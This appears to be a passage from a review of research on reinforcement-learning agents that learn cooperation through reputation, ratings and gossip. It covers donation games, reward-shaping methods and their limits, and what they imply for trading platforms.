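Lin and colleagues reduced the problem to a single learner that joins a population with settled habits. A donor in their game gives any amount from 0 to 1, and the recipient then rates the donor. The learner optimizes only its own payoff, but each gift affects that payoff through a long chain of other agents' decisions.

Ordinary trial and error treats the chain as noise. The reciprocity gradient calculates its effect instead. From public behaviour, the learner builds models of how each other agent gives and rates, then uses them to work out how a small change in its own behaviour would affect its later income. For the simplest chain, the effect of giving slightly more is

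$$-c + b \times \frac{\text{change in later gifts}}{\text{change in reputation}} \times \frac{\text{change in reputation}}{\text{change in rating}} \times \frac{\text{change in rating}}{\text{change in gift}}.$$

Suppose c = 1 and b = 10, and the learner gives 0.1 more, which lowers its payoff by 0.1. If the recipient's rating of the learner rises by 0.08, the learner's average over five ratings rises by 0.016. If two later donors each give 0.016 more as a result, the learner receives an extra 0.32, which is more than it lost. The full method adds up all such chains of effects, including those through other agents' reputations. It treats the learner's ratings of others in the same way, because these also influence how much agents give each other.

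The most demanding test had two other agents. One never gave anything, and the other gave more when its own reputation and its partner's were both high. The learner therefore had to choose whom to help and give useful ratings. With the reciprocity gradient, the learner earned 99% of the full-cooperation benchmark in all 20 runs. With three standard methods, it earned 69 to 80% by helping everyone, including the agent that never gave.

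The learner's payoff fell from 99% to 79% of the benchmark when each agent had only one chance to give to each other agent. The learner still chose whom to help, but it gave everyone the same rating. Rating a partner benefits the rater most directly when that partner comes back, and without repeated meetings the learning signal for ratings was five times weaker. Agents that will never return therefore need another incentive to give honest feedback, such as the payments for reports discussed earlier.

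In populations of up to 30, the method earned 93 to 95% of the benchmark against agents using stern judging. But helping everyone was already close to the best policy in these larger populations, so this is a weaker test than the one with two agents. The other agents also never adapted to the learner. If every agent used the method, each agent's models would go out of date as the others learned. Lin and colleagues did not test this.

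### Gossip when partners keep changing

COOPER's communication network was fixed. Wu and Silva (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, studied networks that change at every step. Agents use fixed rules to form opinions of the agents they observe, and average these opinions with those of agents within a certain distance. An agent's reward is its payoff plus its reputation, which ranges from -1 to 1.

In one experiment, 15 agents played a game in groups of five, redrawn at random each round. Helping gave others twice what the helper gave up. Agents without reputations always ended up defecting, while those with reputations cooperated in about 95% of rounds. How far gossip travelled made little difference. Wu and Silva suggest this was because agents saw enough of one another directly. Another likely reason is that the reputation in an agent's reward was always the average opinion of the whole population,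 however far gossip travelled.

Gossip mattered more in Harvest, a simulated orchard where apples grow back only if agents leave some unpicked. Agents can temporarily remove one another from the game. Without reputation, ten agents stripped the orchard and collected about 50 apples each, compared with more than 110 when reputation was added. Sharing opinions with everyone gave the largest harvest but distributed it less equally, perhaps because agents with a bad reputation were targeted everywhere and could not recover. Local gossip preserved equality and most of the gain in sustainability.

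Two other 2026 studies put Q-learning agents on grids and let reputation affect how they learn. In *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation*, agents with a lower reputation than their neighbours explored more. This gave them more chances to discover that helping could restore their reputation, while well-regarded agents made fewer accidental defections. Making agents with higher reputations explore more instead reduced cooperation. In *Emergence of cooperation*, agents in neighbourhoods with a good reputation gave more weight to their neighbours' payoffs and less to their own. With a payoff of 1 for mutual cooperation, the population cooperated fully until the temptation to defect reached about 0.42. At somewhat higher temptations, it collapsed abruptly into defection.

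### How self-interested are these agents?

Several of these methods succeed by changing the agents' rewards. One test is whether helping would still increase an agent's reward if no partner ever reacted to reputation. If it would, the reward itself explains the cooperation, and the risk of losing future partners isn't needed to sustain it.

The internal reward of Anastassacos and colleagues fails this test. Take b = 5, c = 1 and α = 0.6, and a partner with the same reputation as the agent, so that one decision settles both the real encounter and the imagined one. Helping costs 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 in the real encounter and earns 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 in the imagined one. The agent gains even if nobody ever helps it. (The paper is inconsistent about which weight α refers to, but with the weights reversed, helping looks better still.)

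In Wu and Silva's game, an agent that always helps other helpers gets a payoff of 2 plus up to 1 for reputation, while one that always exploits them gets 3 minus up to 1. With the full reputation adjustment, helping yields 3 and exploiting yields 2, however partners use the reputation information. Even among agents that never help, a lone helper can do as well as the rest, because its reputation makes up for the payoff it gives up by helping. In *Emergence of cooperation*, an agent facing a temptation of 0.42 gains immediately from helping if its neighbours' average reputation is above about 0.54, because its reward then includes enough of the benefit to them.

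LR2 only partly removes the incentive to defect. At β = 0.6, an agent with no reputation that exploits a cooperator for a payoff of 1.3 receives a reward of only 0.78, compared with 1 for an agent with a full reputation that cooperates. But helping a defector still brings a loss, so agents need to expect cooperation from others. The results are sensitive to β. In one game, raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 cut cooperation from 98% to 15%. Lin and colleagues object that LR2 assumes what it is meant to demonstrate, that a good reputation is worth having. They also report that the published program by default adds four times the reputation to the payoff instead of using the paper's formula.

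The adaptive-exploration study counts reputation as part of an agent's success in most of its experiments. When reputation was left out, cooperation was much lower but the effect had the same direction, which is better evidence that exploration itself matters.

For each game, the table lists the benefit of helping per unit of cost. This common scale shows how much the extra rewards contribute.

| Agents | Benefit per unit of cost | Added to the reward | Cooperation |
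|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with stern judging | 5 | Nothing | Hardly more than with useless labels |
| Q-learning with stern judging | 10 | Nothing | About 40% |
| Grid agents that see reputations | 4.3 | Nothing | 0% |
| Grid agents that see reputations | 11 | Nothing | 95% |
| LR2 | 4.3 | Payoff scaled by reputation | 98% |
| Gossip over changing tables | 2 | Reputation | About 95% |
| COOPER, ten agents | 1.7 | Nothing | 73% |

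The studies differ in many other ways, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Still, visible reputations alone worked only when helpers gave up very little, except in COOPER. Its agents played in a group of ten, and each pair met about five times per episode. Agents remembered their last two encounters with each partner, so some of their cooperation may have come from dealing with the same partner again.

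Agents with unmodified rewards also cheat when they can. COOPER helped unconditional helpers slightly less often than it helped agents that watched its reputation. In one of Lin and colleagues' games, the learner exploited partners in good standing for the extra payoff. A profit-seeking seller would behave the same way, and giving agents a bonus for being well regarded may hide the problem.

A market could provide such a bonus in real money through its fees. If a platform took 40% of the profits of sellers with no reputation and nothing from those with a perfect one, a selfish seller would face much the same incentives as an LR2 agent. The experiments would then provide some evidence about the fee's effects, though a seller could avoid it by moving to another platform.

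### From donation games to trade

Trade avoids some of these difficulties. A platform with star ratings sets which end of the scale is good and uses one scoring method, so agents don't have to invent these rules. The flaw in image scoring also matters less when only sellers have ratings, because a buyer that refuses a bad seller loses no reputation. The flaw can return when both sides have ratings. For example, a supplier that turns away a fraudulent customer may receive a complaint for poor service.

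The finding that 20% of seeded agents are enough does not carry over directly, because a seller may gain far more from one cheat than a donor does by refusing. Take the seller from the section on delayed reward, which earns 5 from an honest sale and 45 from a dishonest one, with γ = 0.95. Suppose a share s of buyers permanently avoid any seller that has cheated, and the rest buy from anyone. Honesty pays only if

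$$\frac{5}{1-\gamma} \ge 45 + \frac{\gamma\,(1-s)\,45}{1-\gamma},$$

which requires s to be at least 94%. For Tadelis's seller, which earns $10 by shipping and $15 by not shipping, 35% would be enough. A few honest buying agents can therefore steer a market where cheating is only slightly more profitable than honesty, but not one where a single theft is worth many honest sales.

Cooperation also becomes harder to learn with more agents or more partners. LR2 failed with eight partners per round, and COOPER cooperated about half as often with 60 agents as with ten. A large market has far more participants, although a regular buyer may deal with only a few of them. These methods seem better suited to a small group of firms that trade repeatedly than to an open marketplace of strangers.

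The amount of practice is also unrealistic. Each learner in the experiments with seeded agents went through about two million encounters. No seller could learn honesty that way with real customers, so it would have to train in simulation and hope that real buyers behave similarly. Language models may need less practice because they already know a great deal about reputation. Lin and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Zhu and others in which self-interested language-model agents sustained cooperation through written gossip. They attribute this to social reasoning the models had learned in earlier training, so the study doesn't show that agents can discover the value of a good reputation from payoffs alone.
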